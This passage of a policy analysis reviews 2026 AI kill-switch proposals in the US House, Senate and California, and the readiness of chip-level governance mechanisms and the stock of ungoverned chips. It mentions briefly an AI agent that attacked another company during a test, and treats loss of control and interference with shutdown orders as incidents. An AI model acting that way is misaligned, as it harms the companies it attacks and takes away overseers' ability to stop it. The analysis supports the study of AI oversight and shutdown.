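American lawmakers have mostly stayed out of the argument over chips. The main kill-switch proposals of 2026 put duties on AI companies, and accounts of them mention no requirement to change the hardware. (The Chip Security Act, which does concern hardware, neither requires a kill switch nor forbids one.)

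| Proposal | What companies must be able to do | Who may order a shutdown | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Stop the model, cut off users, suspend accounts | The Secretary of Homeland Security | In committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Shut down an advanced model sold in the US | The company itself | Blocked on a fast-track request, with no vote on its merits |
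| California recommendations | Demonstrate that they can shut a large model down | State officials, if the company refuses to act | Advice, not yet a bill |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, and whose operators offer them to others through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

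Such a company would need "a technical capability" to carry out the actions in the table. It could meet that duty with ordinary software, such as a command that stops the servers from accepting requests. The Secretary could order a shutdown after deciding that a covered incident had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and a loss of control.

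The company would have to preserve the weights and logs, which investigators would want. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, so after 25 days a company that only just met the revenue test could owe as much as the system brings in each year.

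The bill might not have covered the July attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and that the breach began in a test of an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that an incident no longer counts as testing once the agent attacks another company, but it would be better to settle this in the bill's text. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted the House to pass it before this Congress ends in January, after which he would have to reintroduce it.

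NDTV Profit says the Senate bill was rejected but also describes it as a current proposal, while IT Brew treats it as still pending. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Senator John Kennedy asked on 16 September for unanimous consent to speed the bill through, and Senator Rand Paul objected. One objection is enough to stop that procedure, but it doesn't defeat the bill. Paul feared that an open-ended duty would apply to search engines and software that checks drug prescriptions, and he proposed a committee to study the risks instead.

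Under Kennedy's bill, companies would control the switch. That avoids giving the government a new power, but it would help little if a company was unwilling to act.

In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on 18 September that asked for recommendations by 16 November. The order didn't require anyone to install a switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Two years earlier Newsom had vetoed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. His panel has now gone further than that bill in one respect, recommending that state officials be able to order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also wants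 companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, but Newsom is about to leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably decide whether to sign them.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest in several kinds of AI law, but calls their scope and timing uncertain while one party controls Congress and the other the White House.

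### Who could be ordered to stop the leased agent

With the fine-tuned agent, the House bill wouldn't let the Secretary give orders to anyone who could stop it. The firm that runs the agent is mid-sized and probably earns far less than $500 million from it. The neocloud rents out servers and doesn't offer the model. The developer may well meet both tests through its main business, but it handed over readable weights and can't stop the firm's copy.

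A strict regulator might decide that a developer must be able to stop licensed copies too. The developer would then have to keep the key to the weights, as in key release, or stop licensing them for private use. Under that reading, the bill would almost require a hardware control, though it doesn't mention one. California's proposal could apply to the firm or the neocloud only if the eventual bill covered companies that run or host other companies' models.

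### Twenty mechanisms in four grades

A legislature could impose a duty on companies within months, but changing the chips would take much longer. In April 2026, Ansari graded twenty mechanisms by readiness. Some received more than one grade because a simple version exists but a secure one doesn't.

| Grade | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud billing records, site inspections, export controls, refusing a cloud customer |
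| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, location checks in software, chip registries |
| Needs research and development | Plausible, but with no working prototype | Tamper-resistant operation counters, proof of training, off-switches in the chip |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Shared signing, connection limits built into chips |

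Ansari based the grades on publications from 2022 to 2026 and took the more cautious view when sources disagreed. He didn't build or attack any of the mechanisms himself, so the grades rest on what others had reported and can go out of date quickly, as happened with protected work across several GPUs.

The readiest mechanisms also aren't always the strongest. Site inspection gets the top readiness grade, despite the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case. An off-switch in the chip gets a low grade but would be much harder for a reseller to evade if it existed. Ansari finds the same mismatch across the survey, with the mechanisms an international treaty would need most among the least mature.

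### Has the old timetable held?

In January 2024, Aarne and colleagues at CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure governance features. They allowed another four years for the chips to become widespread enough. If work had started immediately, the features would have been ready between mid-2025 and early 2028, and widespread between mid-2029 and early 2032.

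The early end of that range has passed, but according to Ansari, on-chip mechanisms still had no working prototypes in April 2026. The tools that have arrived instead, such as NVIDIA's fleet monitoring, Sentry and confidential computing on several GPUs, are mostly ones that paying customers wanted for other reasons.

The estimate assumed a serious effort by the chip companies, so this doesn't refute it. No leading chipmaker has announced that it is building a licence check into its AI chips, which suggests that the estimated development period hasn't started. If a chipmaker began in January 2027, the same figures would put the first chips between mid-2028 and early 2031 and widespread use between mid-2032 and early 2035.

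### The chips already sold

Old chips would soon hold only a small share of the world's AI computing power. Suppose that total computing power doubles every year, that every new chip needs a licence from some date onwards, and that nobody throws old chips away. After *t* years, the ungoverned share of computing power is 1/2ᵗ, which is 25% after two years and about 6% after four. On this measure, four years is a sensible estimate for how long a new feature would take to spread.

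However, the amount of ungoverned computing has hardly changed. At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, faults would remove less than 2% of the old chips in four years. Owners would retire many more to save electricity and space, but they could sell those chips, and buyers who wanted ungoverned ones would pay extra.

Whether the remaining chips matter depends on what they are used for. If a frontier training run needs 100,000 H100s today, one million old H100s could carry out ten such runs at once. Ansari cites a finding that the computing used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months. If that continued for four years, a frontier run would need 256 times as much computing, equivalent to 25.6 million H100s, and the million old chips would supply about 4% of it.

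But running a model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes only 13 H100s. The same million chips could run nearly 77,000 copies, now or in four years. They could also still train a model as good as today's best, and doing so would probably take fewer chips than it does today, because training methods keep improving. Licensing new chips would therefore gradually restrict who can train frontier models, but for many years it would do little to stop anyone from running a model they already have.

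Delay makes this worse because every chip shipped before the first licensed ones adds to the ungoverned stock. If that stock doubles every year, it will be 2.8 times as large after 18 months and 16 times as large after four years.

Some chipmakers would also stay outside the scheme. Huawei, for example, designs its own AI chips in China and would have no reason to include a lock that the US or its allies controlled. If a fraction *p* of each year's new computing power comes from such companies, the ungoverned share after *t* years is

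*p* + (1 − *p*)/2ᵗ.

The share can never fall below *p*. The table uses an invented figure of 10%.

| Years after the rule starts | Ungoverned share if all new chips are covered | Ungoverned share if 10% are not | Ungoverned computing if 10% are not (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 6% | 16% | 2.5 |

So even a small gap in coverage makes the absolute amount grow instead of shrink, reaching two and a half times its original size in four years.

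How large *p* will be is uncertain. Some assessments that Ansari collects put Chinese chipmaking generations behind in important areas, while others find that some recent Chinese chips approach Western designs. One game-theoretic study in the survey finds that very strict export controls can speed up a rival's own chip development. A licence that foreign buyers distrust could have a similar effect, because every buyer who switches to an uncovered supplier raises *p*. A quorum that buyers accept may therefore cover more chips than a stronger lock controlled by one government.

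The 32 H100s on the leased servers are already among the old chips. Unless NVIDIA added a licence check to them through a firmware update, the neocloud could keep renting them out for as long as they worked, or sell them to someone less careful.
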